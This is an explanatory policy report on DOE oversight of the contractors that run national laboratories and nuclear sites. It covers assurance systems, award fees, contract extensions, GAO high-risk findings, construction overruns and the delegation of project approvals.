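In August 2026 GAO published an audit of three environmental clean-up contracts, at Hanford, Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos. GAO did not choose these contracts to represent all DOE sites. In their latest available declarations, for 2021 and 2022, the Hanford and Idaho field offices rated their operators' assurance systems as effective. Neither office defined "effective" or gave criteria, and GAO could not tell how they had reached that conclusion. The Los Alamos office gave no rating and listed several concerns.

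In January 2024, the operator at Hanford reviewed 33 issues from the two highest levels of significance and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them, or 39 per cent. The sample is small. If the operator chose the issues at random, the true share could plausibly be between about 25 and 56 per cent, and even 25 per cent would be troubling for issues this serious.

The operator discovered this failing itself, which makes the result harder to interpret. The same difficulty arose at Idaho, where the clean-up operator recorded 15 events in eight months that risked exposing workers to too much radiation. An official there said the system could be considered effective because it revealed the trend, or ineffective because it took 15 events to do so. Setting a limit in advance, such as requiring an investigation after the third similar event, would settle the question.

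A 2023 review requested by the Los Alamos clean-up operator's own managers found that staff were reluctant to report issues and that managers pressed them to rank issues as minor. The same year, a training breakdown left people without proper qualifications for tasks that included handling nuclear materials. Work stopped, and waste disposal and clean-up fell 90 days behind.

Little of this reached the clean-up office's headquarters. Officials there did not know about the 15 events at Idaho. They tracked 64 issues across all sites from 2024 and 2025, while the Hanford operator alone identified 2,734 in fiscal year 2024. Headquarters need not follow every minor fault, but its officials could not explain how they chose the 64. They had not carried out their planned assessments of field offices since 2020.

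The clean-up office's federal staff fell by a third between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, from 1,272 to 856. Its officials told GAO they expected to rely more on assurance systems, particularly because of staff shortages. The NNSA's field offices had said much the same in 2013. DOE accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to define effectiveness.

### How much of this evidence concerns laboratories?

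Y-12 is a production plant, so the break-in and the leaked test provide little direct evidence about research. The Sandia findings and the 2013 judgement that the Los Alamos system was immature do concern laboratories. Three of the seven field offices in GAO's survey oversaw laboratories, but the published totals combine their answers with those of the offices overseeing the plants and the Nevada site.

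The 2024 study also covers a mix of laboratory and other operators. Its nine operators appear to include those of four laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Idaho and Oak Ridge. The others ran weapons plants, the Nevada site or clean-up work. The 2026 audit covers only clean-up contracts. Two of the three are for work on laboratory land, but separate companies hold them, and the audit did not review the laboratories' own operators.

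Oak Ridge is the only Office of Science laboratory in this evidence, and it was included only because of its nuclear facilities. Reviewers looked almost entirely at safety, security and emergency planning. The findings therefore give good reason to doubt self-assurance for hazardous work at laboratories, but hardly any information about whether operators judge their own science honestly.

### Was the policy wrong or misapplied?

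Supporters of "eyes on, hands off" can make a good case that officials misapplied a sound policy at Y-12, because NAP-21 still required direct checks of nuclear security. Pantex, which belonged to the same agency, treated cameras as critical and required federal approval for temporary measures. If Y-12 had done the same, a federal official would have had to decide whether sending a guard was an acceptable substitute for a working camera.

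But the misunderstanding was too widespread to blame on a few people. DOE inspectors thought "eyes on, hands off" required them to consult contractors at high-security sites, and an official at Y-12 said he had been instructed not to examine how the operator worked. The NNSA had told its offices to rely more on operators while hoping to employ fewer federal staff, so it should have expected some offices to conclude that they ought to step back.

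The affirmation reviews are harder to defend. They were part of the policy, the NNSA carried them out, and Y-12 passed 13 months before the break-in. Here officials did use the method they had designed to test whether an operator could be trusted, and Y-12's passing result was wrong.

Later findings weaken the defence further. The NNSA replaced NAP-21 in 2016, but reviewers in 2022 and 2026 still found federal offices relying on assurance systems without a clear way to judge them. DOE has tended to rely on these systems most when it had too few people who could judge them.

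None of these studies shows that checking every action would work better, because none compares similar sites under the two approaches. Direct federal supervision had also missed serious problems at Rocky Flats and Brookhaven. In the 2024 study, operators' systems found most of the recorded safety issues, and federal staff would lose that information if DOE abandoned those systems. The evidence better supports keeping the systems and adding federal spot checks and time limits on temporary measures, as in the earlier camera example.

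## Do fees and the threat of replacement discipline an operator?

A federal official who finds a broken camera still has to get the operator to repair it and keep its cameras working after that. Short of running the site itself, DOE can pay the operator less at the end of the year, or let the contract expire and hire another operator. Both threats depend on a yearly evaluation of the operator's performance.

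### From goals to grades to money

Before each fiscal year, the Office of Science writes an evaluation plan for each of its laboratories and attaches it to the contract. The plan's eight goals cover research, large scientific facilities, management of research programs, leadership, safety, business systems, buildings and security. Each goal has a few objectives, and officials can add specific results they want that year, which the Department of Energy calls "notable outcomes".

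At the end of the year, the offices that pay for the research score the science goals, and the site office scores the operational ones. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratory Performance Appraisal Process* uses a scale from 0 to 4.3 with matching letter grades, and a B+ is the pass mark. A goal's score is the weighted sum of its objectives' scores, according to the Department of Energy's *Section J. Appendix B*, the fiscal year 2024 plan for Berkeley Lab. If one objective counts for 60 per cent of a goal and scores 3.8, and the other scores 3.3, the goal scores 3.6, which is an A-.

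The goals produce one overall score for science and one for operations. The Office of Science's standard fee table, shown here down to a C, converts the two scores into a fee. The science grade sets a percentage of the available fee, and the operations grade sets a multiplier for that percentage.

| Grade | Score | Fee earned for science | Multiplier for operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.1–4.3 | 100% | 1.00 |
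| A | 3.8–4.0 | 97% | 1.00 |
| A- | 3.5–3.7 | 94% | 1.00 |
| B+ | 3.1–3.4 | 91% | 1.00 |
| B | 2.8–3.0 | 88% | 0.95 |
| B- | 2.5–2.7 | 85% | 0.90 |
| C+ | 2.1–2.4 | 75% | 0.85 |
| C | 1.8–2.0 | 50% | 0.75 |

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory's operator can earn a fee of up to $6 million. The operator scores 3.6 for science and 3.2 for operations, so it earns 94 per cent, or $5.64 million. If its operations score fell to 2.9, the multiplier would fall to 0.95 and the fee to about $5.36 million. With an operations score of 2.3, a C+, it would earn about $4.79 million.

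Because the table multiplies the two results, good science cannot fully make up for poor operations. But the operator earns nothing extra for an operations grade above B+, and the penalties near the pass mark are mild. An operator that barely passes in both science and operations still gets 91 per cent of the available fee.

Fermilab's operator earned 91 per cent of its available fee in fiscal year 2025, or about $3.5 million, while Argonne's earned 94 per cent, or $6 million, according to WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026). Fermilab's operator earned this although some of the laboratory's individual goals fell below a B+. Evaluators also criticized the laboratory's financial systems. In April it had found a projected budget gap of about $29 million, which it closed by the end of the year. The gap was about 3.8 per cent of the laboratory's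 budget, which implies a budget of roughly $760 million. The operator's entire available fee was therefore about half of 1 per cent of that budget.

The NNSA rates operators in words instead of letters, from "Excellent" to "Unsatisfactory", and the FAR has long tied each rating to a range of award fee: 91 to 100 per cent for Excellent, 76 to 90 for Very Good, 51 to 75 for Good, no more than 50 for Satisfactory and nothing for Unsatisfactory. The agency can add targets partway through the year, as it did for Livermore in its *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. It draws its evidence from headquarters, the field offices and the operator's own assurance system, according to NNSA's *Y-12 FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). The operator therefore supplies some of the information that determines its fee, a weakness that had already produced misleadingly good ratings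 before the Y-12 break-in.

### How much money is at stake?

In 2015 the award fee available to a laboratory's operator averaged 1.76 per cent of the laboratory's DOE budget, according to Glauthier and colleagues. The fee available at two of the weapons laboratories was much higher. The table lists those sums alongside the fiscal 2025 results from Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

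| Laboratory | Available fee around 2015 | Share of DOE budget | Rating for 2025 | Share of fee earned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $63.4 million | 3.17% | Very Good | 89% |
| Livermore | $45.9 million | 3.83% | Excellent | About 91% |
| Sandia | $28.1 million | 1.56% | Excellent | 92% |

These are large sums for a company that risks little of its own money. But the operator can expect to receive most of the fee every year, so its incentive depends on the part that varies with its performance. Seven of the NNSA's eight main operators earned between 89 and 92 per cent of the available fee in 2025. If the fee available at Los Alamos were still $63.4 million, the difference between 89 and 92 per cent would be worth about $1.9 million to its operator.

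The seven reports describe quite different years, although all seven operators may have performed about equally well overall. Los Alamos had overruns on construction projects and problems with the conduct of operations, while the operator of the Nevada site found a different approach to fire protection that saved one project $20 million. On the rating scale, these differences amounted to three percentage points.

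The eighth operator, at Savannah River, had part of its fee tied to clearly defined milestones, and it earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million. The NNSA said it had "underperformed" on a plutonium plant under construction, yet still rated it Very Good overall. Milestones separate good performance from bad more clearly than a general rating does, but they suit construction and deliveries better than research, because a laboratory that must promise a discovery by a set date will promise a small one.

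### Extra years as a reward

Many contracts also let an operator earn a longer term. At Fermilab, for example, a new operator took over in January 2025 with a five-year term and the chance to earn up to 15 more years, under terms set out in the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025).

The first three evaluations together determine whether the operator earns its first extension, which lasts three years. The operator needed at least a B+ for both science and operations in the first evaluation. It needs an A- for science and a B+ for operations in the second and third, which cover fiscal years 2026 and 2027. After that, each good year can earn the operator one more year. An operator that misses the first extension, or misses an extension three times, cannot earn any more. DOE can take back up to three earned years after a serious failure.

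The chance of a contract extension is a much stronger incentive than the fee. The difference between a B+ and an A- in science is worth only about $115,000 a year to Fermilab's operator, but a B+ in 2026 or 2027 would end its chance of staying beyond 2029 without a new competition.

DOE has already loosened part of the test. The original contract also required at least a B+ on every science goal and a B- on every operational goal in the later evaluations. The two sides removed that requirement in October 2025, so the operator can now earn an extension despite a low grade in one area if its average is high enough. Fermilab received only a B in 2025 for project management, which the Office of Science grades as part of science. Under the old wording, the same grade in a later year would have ruled out an extension regardless of the operator's average.

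The NNSA had gone further in fiscal year 2012, when it extended two contracts even though the recommended ratings were too low to qualify. One was for Los Alamos, whose operator received a waiver. Leniency can be reasonable, since a competition is disruptive and a rating just below the minimum may not justify one. But the minimum was supposed to settle that question in advance. An operator that has seen the agency waive it has less reason to believe that it will lose the contract after the next poor rating.

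### The drum that burst

The threat became real two years later. On 14 February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository in southern New Mexico. Los Alamos had packed the drum while hurrying to meet a deadline agreed with the state for removing old waste. Workers had used wheat-based cat litter instead of mineral litter to soak up liquid, and the wheat litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. The accident exposed more than 20 workers to small amounts of radiation and stopped the repository from taking waste for almost three years.

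For fiscal year 2014 the NNSA paid the operator, Los Alamos National Security, about $6.25 million of the $63.4 million available in fees. It also took back a contract year the operator had already earned. In December 2015, after another evaluation in which the operator did not earn an extension, the agency decided to put the contract up for competition. A new operator, Triad National Security, took over on 1 November 2018.

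DOE can therefore impose a serious penalty. But the loss of about $57 million was small compared with the cost of recovering the repository, which was hundreds of millions of dollars and was mostly paid by the government. DOE changed operators more than four and a half years after the accident. DOE's own investigators blamed both the operator and weak federal supervision, but a competition replaces only the operator.

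A simple calculation shows why the agency needs both penalties, and why their credibility matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut helps an operator meet a milestone worth $2 million in fee but adds one percentage point to the chance of a serious accident:

- If an accident would cost the operator $57 million in fee, the shortcut carries an expected loss of $570,000, so it still pays.
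- If an accident would also cost the operator the contract, and with it five years of fees at $50 million a year, the expected loss rises by $2.5 million to about $3.1 million. The shortcut no longer pays.
- If the operator thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the agency would really replace it, the expected loss falls to about $1.2 million, and the shortcut pays again.

Real managers also care about their colleagues' safety and their own reputations, so most would refuse some profitable shortcuts. The fee also goes not to them but to the operator, and so to the companies and universities behind it, which may know nothing about the drum. But the calculation shows that when the agency waives a minimum rating to avoid one disruptive competition, it weakens the threat of replacement at every other site.

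### The case for a fixed fee

Glauthier and colleagues wanted DOE to stop tying laboratory fees to ratings and instead pay a fixed fee at a competitive rate. They thought incentive fees might suit some production work but not research. In their view, the yearly rating had led to "excessive box checking" and high fees made operators look like ordinary contractors pursuing profit, and both had damaged trust between DOE and some of its laboratories.

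The proposal still included consequences for bad performance. A laboratory that did well would get more freedom, while one that did badly would lose some of its authority or face more frequent milestones until it improved. DOE would not punish the other laboratories for its mistakes. These penalties have an advantage over a fee cut because they fall on the people who run the laboratory instead of on a distant parent company. They also involve officials more closely in the work that went wrong. But they require federal staff who can judge when a laboratory has improved, and DOE has fewer of those than it did in 2015.

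The commission's main example was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. Around 2009 NASA replaced the laboratory's incentive fee with a fixed one. Staff told the commission that the change had made the yearly fee process less bureaucratic. They still had a reason to do well, because the laboratory's research money from NASA rose or fell with the quality of its work.

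This evidence is encouraging but weak. It comes from the people whose fees NASA had stopped tying to performance grades, and Charles Elachi, then the laboratory's director, sat on the commission. The commission reported less paperwork but did not report better spacecraft. NASA can also move a planetary mission elsewhere more easily than the NNSA can move the production of plutonium parts. When only one laboratory can do the work, cutting its research money also hurts the sponsor.

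POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* objected to the commission's whole approach. The watchdog group pointed out that the three weapons laboratories had accounted for two-thirds of the financial penalties imposed on the 17 laboratories over 20 years. That supports closer supervision of those three. It is less useful for judging whether fees discipline operators, because the penalties accumulated at laboratories that already had large sums at risk. The weapons laboratories also do more dangerous and heavily regulated work, so they would probably incur more penalties however their operators were paid.

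Industry executives raised a different objection in February 2015. They warned that DOE would risk losing competition for its contracts unless it offered performance and award fees, Nartker and Fletcher (2015) reported in *Without Fee Incentives, DOE Risks Losing Competition, Industry Execs Say*. The executives stood to gain from the fees, but they also knew what would make their companies bid.

How large the fee should be is a separate question from whether it should depend on a rating. A company deciding whether to bid cares mostly about the size, and might well prefer a guaranteed $20 million to an uncertain $25 million. The commission wanted a fixed fee that took account of the operator's risks and investment, so its proposal would not necessarily have driven bidders away. However, federal purchasing rules limit fixed fees, so choosing a fixed fee also restricts how large it can be.

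### The NNSA argues against its own system

In September 2022 some of the NNSA's executives came out against award fees. The agency had asked a six-person team to find out what was slowing it down as it tried to modernize several warheads at once. The team interviewed more than 250 people, most of them senior officials and managers at the sites. It reported its findings in *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

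The team found that the fee did not motivate most of the workforce or even the top managers at the sites, and that it often put those managers at odds with their corporate boards over the desire for a high rating. Both findings can be true because a fee can matter to a board that receives it and not to a laboratory director who doesn't. The board then presses the director to pursue the rating. The problem grows when the same companies jointly own several operators and compete with one another for the next contract.

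Site leaders were almost as negative about the parent companies. At every site but one, they agreed that the parents brought no substantive or lasting benefit, even though the promise of corporate expertise is one reason for hiring companies at all. However, managers might be expected to criticize their head office, and the team gave no independent measure of what the parents contributed.

Operators and many federal staff found the evaluations too subjective and too focused on the latest incident or delay, whether or not it mattered strategically. Field offices sometimes gave an operator feedback during the year that headquarters then contradicted in the final report. Operators often learned of a complaint too late to fix the problem. An incentive works badly if operators cannot tell which actions will change the result.

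Barela and colleagues found one clear benefit of award fees. The NNSA's acquisition office told them the fees had dramatically increased the number of companies bidding, confirming what the industry executives had said. But the team doubted the extra bidders were worth having if they neither saved much money nor improved the sites.

Except for complex construction, the team recommended that the agency drop award fees or confine them to a few tangible priorities. It also wanted five-year contracts with five-year extensions that the operator would earn through good performance, so that a typical successful contract would last at least ten years. Contracts usually ran for five years, followed by extensions of one or two years, which staff took as a sign that the NNSA meant to hold a new competition at the end however well the operator did.

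In 2012 the agency weakened the threat of replacement by keeping operators whose ratings were too low. If the staff were right, it also weakened the threat by routinely holding competitions regardless of performance, which would put good operators at risk along with bad ones. In both cases, an operator's future depends less on its conduct than one would expect from the contract.

### What the NNSA did with the proposals

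A month later, NNSA head Jill Hruby had not decided whether to adopt any of the team's 18 recommendations (Leone 2022, *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*). The agency eventually turned them into 15 reforms, and GAO published a review of the results in February 2025.

The NNSA kept the award fee. Its staff told GAO that federal rules on fixed fees would have forced it to offer a smaller percentage, which they thought would be too weak an incentive. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that the larger fee did not motivate the people running the sites. It makes more sense as an argument about attracting bidders. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for the Nevada site, dated that December, still describes an award-fee contract.

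The agency adopted the team's proposal on contract length at only one site. In June 2024 it awarded a new contract for Pantex, the weapons plant in Texas, with a five-year term and three possible five-year extensions, so the operator could stay for 20 years. The NNSA told GAO that it would evaluate the Pantex contract as a model for future ones. It planned to extend its existing contracts only to the longest term their options already allowed. The exception was the joint contract for Pantex and Y-12, which it extended for Y-12 only.

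Longer terms let an operator plan ahead without putting its staff through a competition every few years. But an extension that every operator receives does not reward performance. The five-year steps at Pantex also make an extension harder to refuse. An official can refuse one extra year as a warning, but refusing five means starting the search for a replacement, and an official may accept a good deal of poor work before doing that.

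Several other proposals shrank as the agency carried them out. The team had wanted to free operators from most controls on pay, but the NNSA kept them because it could not easily judge whether higher costs were reasonable. An attempt to simplify Livermore's contract began with a list of more than 200 "pain points", but most came from old policies at the laboratory or its field office rather than the contract. The yearly evaluation did change roughly as the team had proposed. Officials said it had become more transparent, and the agency began testing software to record feedback during the year.

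GAO's main criticism was that the NNSA could not tell whether the reforms worked. The NNSA counted 11 of the 15 as "implemented", which meant only that the team in charge had stopped taking significant action. These 11 included the reform of contract terms and fees, although the NNSA had rejected half of it. For most of the six reforms that GAO examined closely, the plans lacked clear goals or data to measure progress. By September 2024 the NNSA had disbanded the structure that tracked the reforms.

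GAO also objected that the evidence for the reforms came mostly from interviews. Many of the people interviewed worked for the operators, which would gain from longer contracts and fewer controls. The NNSA had not consulted DOE's independent inspectors or the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board while developing the reforms, and both worried about how the reforms would affect risk.

GAO used the Uranium Processing Facility, a large plant under construction at Y-12, to show what could go wrong. The plant was about $4 billion over budget and six years late. In its own analysis, the NNSA blamed poor work by the contractor. The project office at Y-12 said officials had given the contractor's professional judgement more weight than their own staff's opinion, and that this had helped hide the problem. The NNSA accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to monitor whether its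 reforms increased the risk of waste and fraud.

### What changes when the operator changes?

Most of a laboratory's staff stay when its operator changes, as do the buildings, the federal supervisors and most of the rules. Barela and colleagues estimated that roughly 70 to 120 people at each site had to either leave at the end of a contract or compete for their own jobs.

Replacement should therefore help most when the senior managers caused the problem. It should help less when the cause is a worn-out building, a bad procedure that the same staff still use, or an instruction from DOE. Los Alamos is the best recent test. GAO titled its 2022 review of the laboratory *Contractor Improving in Safety and Other Areas but Still Faces Challenges*, which suggests that changing the operator helped, although the laboratory might have improved anyway after such a public failure. In 2025 Triad still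 had the lowest percentage of the seven that Exchange Monitor listed, partly because of its conduct of operations.

After the accident, DOE also took the clean-up of old waste away from the laboratory's operator, and it later gave the work to a separate company. By 2023 that company had its own reporting and training problems.

A new operator often includes organizations that were behind the old one. The University of California was a partner in the company that lost Los Alamos and in the one that replaced it. DOE opened Fermilab's contract to competition after poor evaluations, then awarded it to a company formed by the previous operator's two parents, the University of Chicago and Universities Research Association, with two firms added. This may have been the best offer, but the threat of replacement is weaker when a parent can lose a contract through one company and win it back through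 another.

A shortage of bidders helps explain this. GAO found in 2016 that about half of DOE's fiscal year 2015 spending on management and operating contracts went to contracts awarded without competition or after a single offer. The work requires rare skills, and companies must spend heavily on bids they may lose. The figure covers the whole department, not just the laboratories, but it shows that award fees do not guarantee DOE a choice of operators.

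Competitions also burden the laboratory. People at the sites told Barela and colleagues that each one takes up the leadership's attention for about two years, the year before the decision and the year of the handover. Ambitious staff turn down promotions into posts they might lose. GAO reported that the NNSA had sometimes extended contracts without competition because it lacked the staff to run one.

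The NNSA asked for bids to run Savannah River on 27 February 2026, and in August it used its last option to keep the current operator until 30 September 2027, in an extension worth up to $2.3 billion, according to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*. DOE said it wanted continuity for the workforce while it ran the competition. The decision was reasonable, because nobody could responsibly leave a nuclear site without an operator. It also let an operator that had earned well under half of its milestone fee in 2025 keep the site for another year because its replacement was not ready.

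## Why has the department's contract management been called high-risk since 1990?

Fees and the threat of replacement put only weak pressure on operators to control costs, so DOE has to supervise the spending itself. GAO has doubted DOE's ability to do so since 1990, when it included the department's contract management on its first High-Risk List. Part of DOE's contract management is still on the list.

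### Getting off the list

GAO's *High Risk List* names federal programs that are seriously vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. GAO generally updates it every two years, at the start of each new Congress. The list had 14 areas in 1990 (GAO, 2001) and 38 in 2025. A listing draws the attention of Congress but carries no penalty of its own.

To leave the list, an agency must satisfy five criteria:

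1. Leadership commitment: strong support from the people at the top.
2. Capacity: enough staff and resources to resolve the problem.
3. Action plan: a plan that identifies the root cause and sets out the remedies.
4. Monitoring: a program for checking independently that the remedies work and last.
5. Demonstrated progress: evidence that the agency is carrying out the remedies and resolving the problem.

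Most of these concern the agency's preparations, and only the fifth requires results. An agency can therefore meet most of them while its projects still run over budget.

### Why DOE was on the first list

GAO's *Energy Management* (1992) gave two reasons for listing DOE as high-risk. The department covered nearly all of its contractors' costs, and it did not adequately oversee their work. An operator therefore lost little by overspending, and officials might not notice. About 90 per cent of DOE's budget went to contractors, more than $17 billion in fiscal year 1990.

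GAO's 1993 testimony to Congress, *Energy Management*, traced the problem to the Manhattan Project, when the government gave contractors wide latitude to enlist them. DOE had since spent $1.6 billion to supply its managers and staff with information, but GAO found that the department still lacked the management and financial information needed to manage its contracts.

DOE's contract management was listed as high-risk in 1990, when the Tiger Teams were touring the sites and recording every breach they found. Five years later, the Galvin report criticized excessive direction. These criticisms are compatible because they concern different things, so DOE's oversight can't be described as simply too lax or too strict. Checking the labels on waste drums, for example, doesn't show whether a contractor's bill is reasonable.

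### How the listing shrank

In January 2009 GAO took the Office of Science off the high-risk list because it had improved its project management. That left the NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, DOE's clean-up office. In February 2013 GAO narrowed the listing again, to those two offices' contracts and major projects (those costing $750 million or more), because DOE was managing smaller projects better.

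DOE met three of the five criteria in 2013 but only one in 2015, according to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*. The department had said in 2011 that it had dealt with most of the root causes of its problems, but it had kept announcing new remedies since then. GAO took this as a sign that DOE had not found the root causes.

The table compares the 2015 ratings with those in two GAO reports, *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management for the National Nuclear Security* (2019) and the latest *High-Risk Series* (2025).

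| Criterion | Both offices, 2015 | Both offices, 2019 | NNSA, 2025 | Clean-up office, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Capacity | Not met | Not met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Action plan | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Demonstrated progress | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |

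The department's most persistent weakness has been its limited capacity to supervise contractors. In 2018 the Office of Personnel Management found the NNSA understaffed in every function and recommended more employees than the law allowed. Congress was demanding better supervision while limiting the agency's staff, and GAO asked it to reconsider the limit.

In the 2025 edition, GAO said that the clean-up office might come off the list once it finished its current reforms. That now looks optimistic, because the ratings reflect events only up to the start of January 2025, before the office lost many of its federal staff. GAO had also raised the monitoring rating partly because of revised procedures that it expected the office to adopt.

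A year later, GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reported that headquarters could not consistently see key project documents and that its cost data did not match the sites'. The estimated cost of the office's most expensive long-running activities had risen by about $75 billion since 2022. Officials replied that they had known of the increases and had included them in earlier estimates sent to Congress. By June 2026 DOE had begun adding the missing project reviews to its database, and GAO closed the related recommendation. GAO's August audit also found headquarters poorly informed about problems at its sites, so removal from the high-risk list in 2027 would be hard to justify.

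Both offices were still on the list in July 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary. DOE had 270 GAO recommendations outstanding across all subjects. It had carried out 73 per cent of those that GAO made five years earlier, slightly below the government-wide rate of 77 per cent. DOE acts on most of GAO's recommendations, so refusal to follow them cannot alone explain its 36 years on the list.

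### The overruns

The NNSA's construction record is the strongest evidence for keeping it on the list. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) examined 28 projects that each cost $100 million or more. Sixteen had an approved baseline, which sets what the project will deliver, its cost and its completion date. By June 2025, those 16 were a combined $4.8 billion over their original baselines, up from $2.1 billion in 2023. Their combined delay had grown from 9 years to 30.

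The 30 years of delay is a sum across the 16 projects, so no single project is that late. Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 are each about six years late, and together they account for 12 years of the total and $3.8 billion of the extra cost. The table shows some of the 16 projects.

| Project | Site | Original baseline | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, main building | Y-12 | $4,732 million | 57% | 73 months |
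| Uranium Processing Facility, salvage building | Y-12 | $1,180 million | 91% | 73 months |
| X-ray source for plutonium experiments | Nevada | $1,800 million | 22% | 32 months |
| Tunnels and support for those experiments | Nevada | $560 million | 48% | 35 months |
| High explosives laboratory | Pantex | $228 million | 32% | 12 months |
| Calciner, which turns recovered uranium into a dry solid | Y-12 | $108 million | 97% | 51 months |
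| Refit of the plutonium area, third phase | Los Alamos | $236 million | 5% | 17 months |

Cost overruns in the portfolio extend beyond the Uranium Processing Facility. Without that facility's two big buildings, the other 14 projects are about 12 per cent over their combined baseline. That figure is lowered by six projects that report no overrun. According to GAO, three of those were revising their baselines and the other three had only just begun to report. The remaining eight are 31 per cent over. The NNSA's target is to complete 90 per cent of its projects within 10 per cent of the baseline cost.

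The total also leaves out projects that have no baseline yet, and the estimates for some of those have grown far more. The main building of a plutonium plant at Savannah River had a preliminary cost range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, but the NNSA estimated in its fiscal year 2026 budget papers that it would cost over $22 billion. A lithium plant at Y-12 had a range of $871 million to $1.5 billion and could now cost more than $6 billion. The NNSA will presumably set baselines near the new figures, so most of this growth will never count as an overrun. This has already happened with the Uranium Processing Facility, where the top of the estimated range rose from $1.1 billion in 2004 to $6.5 billion in 2012. GAO blamed the project's cost increases mainly on inaccurate assumptions in the estimates. DOE put the additional cost of raising the roof by 13 feet to fit the equipment at $540 million.

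NNSA officials blamed poor project management by operators, poor work by their suppliers, and rising prices. According to the agency's documents, the operator at the Uranium Processing Facility replanned the work so often that the changes masked its performance. Large projects track progress by comparing the budgeted value of the work completed with the value planned for that date. If the operator keeps changing the plan to match the work, the comparison looks fine while the completion date slips, and officials who read the reports every month can still learn of the problem late.

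The sponsor caused some of the cost growth itself. At Savannah River, the NNSA decided that a training center should have equipment closely matching the real plant's, and the estimate rose from $370 million to over $2 billion. Closer supervision of the operator would not have prevented this increase. In August 2025, the NNSA withdrew some of these requirements, which cut the cost substantially.

DOE builds many large, unusual projects, and such projects also overrun under other kinds of contract. By mid-2024, four of the eight NASA projects that GAO tracked at over $2 billion had exceeded their cost baselines.

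### Five decisions before a building opens

DOE tries to prevent overruns mainly through Order 413.3B, which applies to projects costing more than $50 million. It divides a project into stages, and a senior official must approve each one before work continues. These approvals are called critical decisions.

| Critical decision | What the official approves |
|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for the project, without settling on a particular building |
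| CD-1 | The preferred option, with preliminary ranges for its cost and completion date |
| CD-2 | The baseline |
| CD-3 | The start of construction |
| CD-4 | Completion and the move into operation |

The version of the order that GAO examined in 2026 assigned these approvals by cost. The Deputy Secretary was responsible for projects of $750 million or more, an under secretary for those from $100 million to $750 million, and the head of a program office for smaller ones. Each could delegate this responsibility to a less senior official.

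The order also required people outside the project team to review the design before CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3. For projects of $100 million or more, outside reviewers had to judge before CD-2 whether the team could deliver what it had promised, and other specialists produced a separate cost estimate from the same technical information. Peer reviewers, who could come from other laboratories, then examined the project at least once a year until it was finished.

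The Office of Science has had a general exemption from the order since 2011, but its officials told GAO that they follow its principles anyway.

### The March 2025 memorandum

The memorandum *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright, 2025) raised the limit for delegated projects to $300 million and cut back independent reviews. Projects between $300 million and $1 billion would need these reviews only at specific critical decisions, "subject to sustained successful project execution". Projects above $1 billion would keep the full requirements.

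Under the old thresholds, the Under Secretary for Science or another federal official would approve each stage of a $200 million laboratory building, and the building would go through all the reviews described above. Under the memorandum, the laboratory's director can approve each stage. The separate cost estimates before CD-2 and CD-3 remain, because Congress has required them since 2011 for projects above $100 million, but the other reviews become optional.

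A director works for the operator, so this is a bigger change than moving a decision down the federal hierarchy. The organisation that proposes the building, estimates its cost and manages its construction now also decides whether the project is ready to proceed.

GAO reported in July 2026 that the department was managing 80 projects that each cost more than $50 million at these laboratories and the NNSA's other sites, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. The changes could affect 66 of them, including 41 that cost up to $300 million and 25 that cost between $300 million and $1 billion. DOE had put its revision of the order on hold, partly because a senior official had left, but its offices went ahead with the changes. It did not write the new limit into its standing rules until it issued the August 2026 directives.

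### Twenty projects, and a legal disagreement

In April 2025 the Office of Science gave the directors of nine laboratories authority to approve 20 projects. Their estimated costs in GAO's list total between $2.5 billion and $2.8 billion, about 4 per cent of the value of the whole portfolio. Many are routine, such as new utility lines and a user support center. Others are scientific equipment, including a supercomputer at Berkeley Lab and a device at Oak Ridge for exposing materials to plasma.

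The office has been fairly careful in using its new power to delegate. It kept eight projects of $300 million or less that it could have delegated, for reasons that included staff shortages at a laboratory, poor performance, an unsettled scope and nuclear hazards. A director who receives a project must keep reporting data to DOE, and the office can take the project back if it has continuing problems.

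The Office of Nuclear Energy also delegated two projects to the director of Idaho National Laboratory. The NNSA delegated none of its 13 eligible projects. Its lawyers had advised that approving critical decisions involves "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only federal employees may do.

Two parts of the same department therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether an operator may hold this authority. GAO reported the advice of the NNSA's lawyers without saying whether it was correct. If it is, the other 22 delegations are in doubt. Otherwise, the weapons laboratories have missed out on a freedom the Secretary meant them to have. In the Department of Energy's *ICYMI* (2025), a set of statements, Los Alamos director Thom Mason had predicted savings of tens of millions of dollars on the laboratory's projects under $300 million.

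The $300 million limit has a weakness because it depends on an estimate. One of the delegated projects, a replacement of utility lines at Berkeley Lab, is estimated to cost between $169 million and $386 million, so it could end up well above the limit. An operator that wants to keep control of a project also has a reason to prefer an estimate just below the limit.

### The case for speed

The laboratory directors themselves proposed the $300 million figure. John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory and chair of the directors' council, argued that "$50 million doesn't buy what it used to", as Zhang (2025) reported in *DOE Eases Regulation of National Labs*. Wagner thinks the full process suits a complicated machine such as a new neutron source but adds little to an office building.

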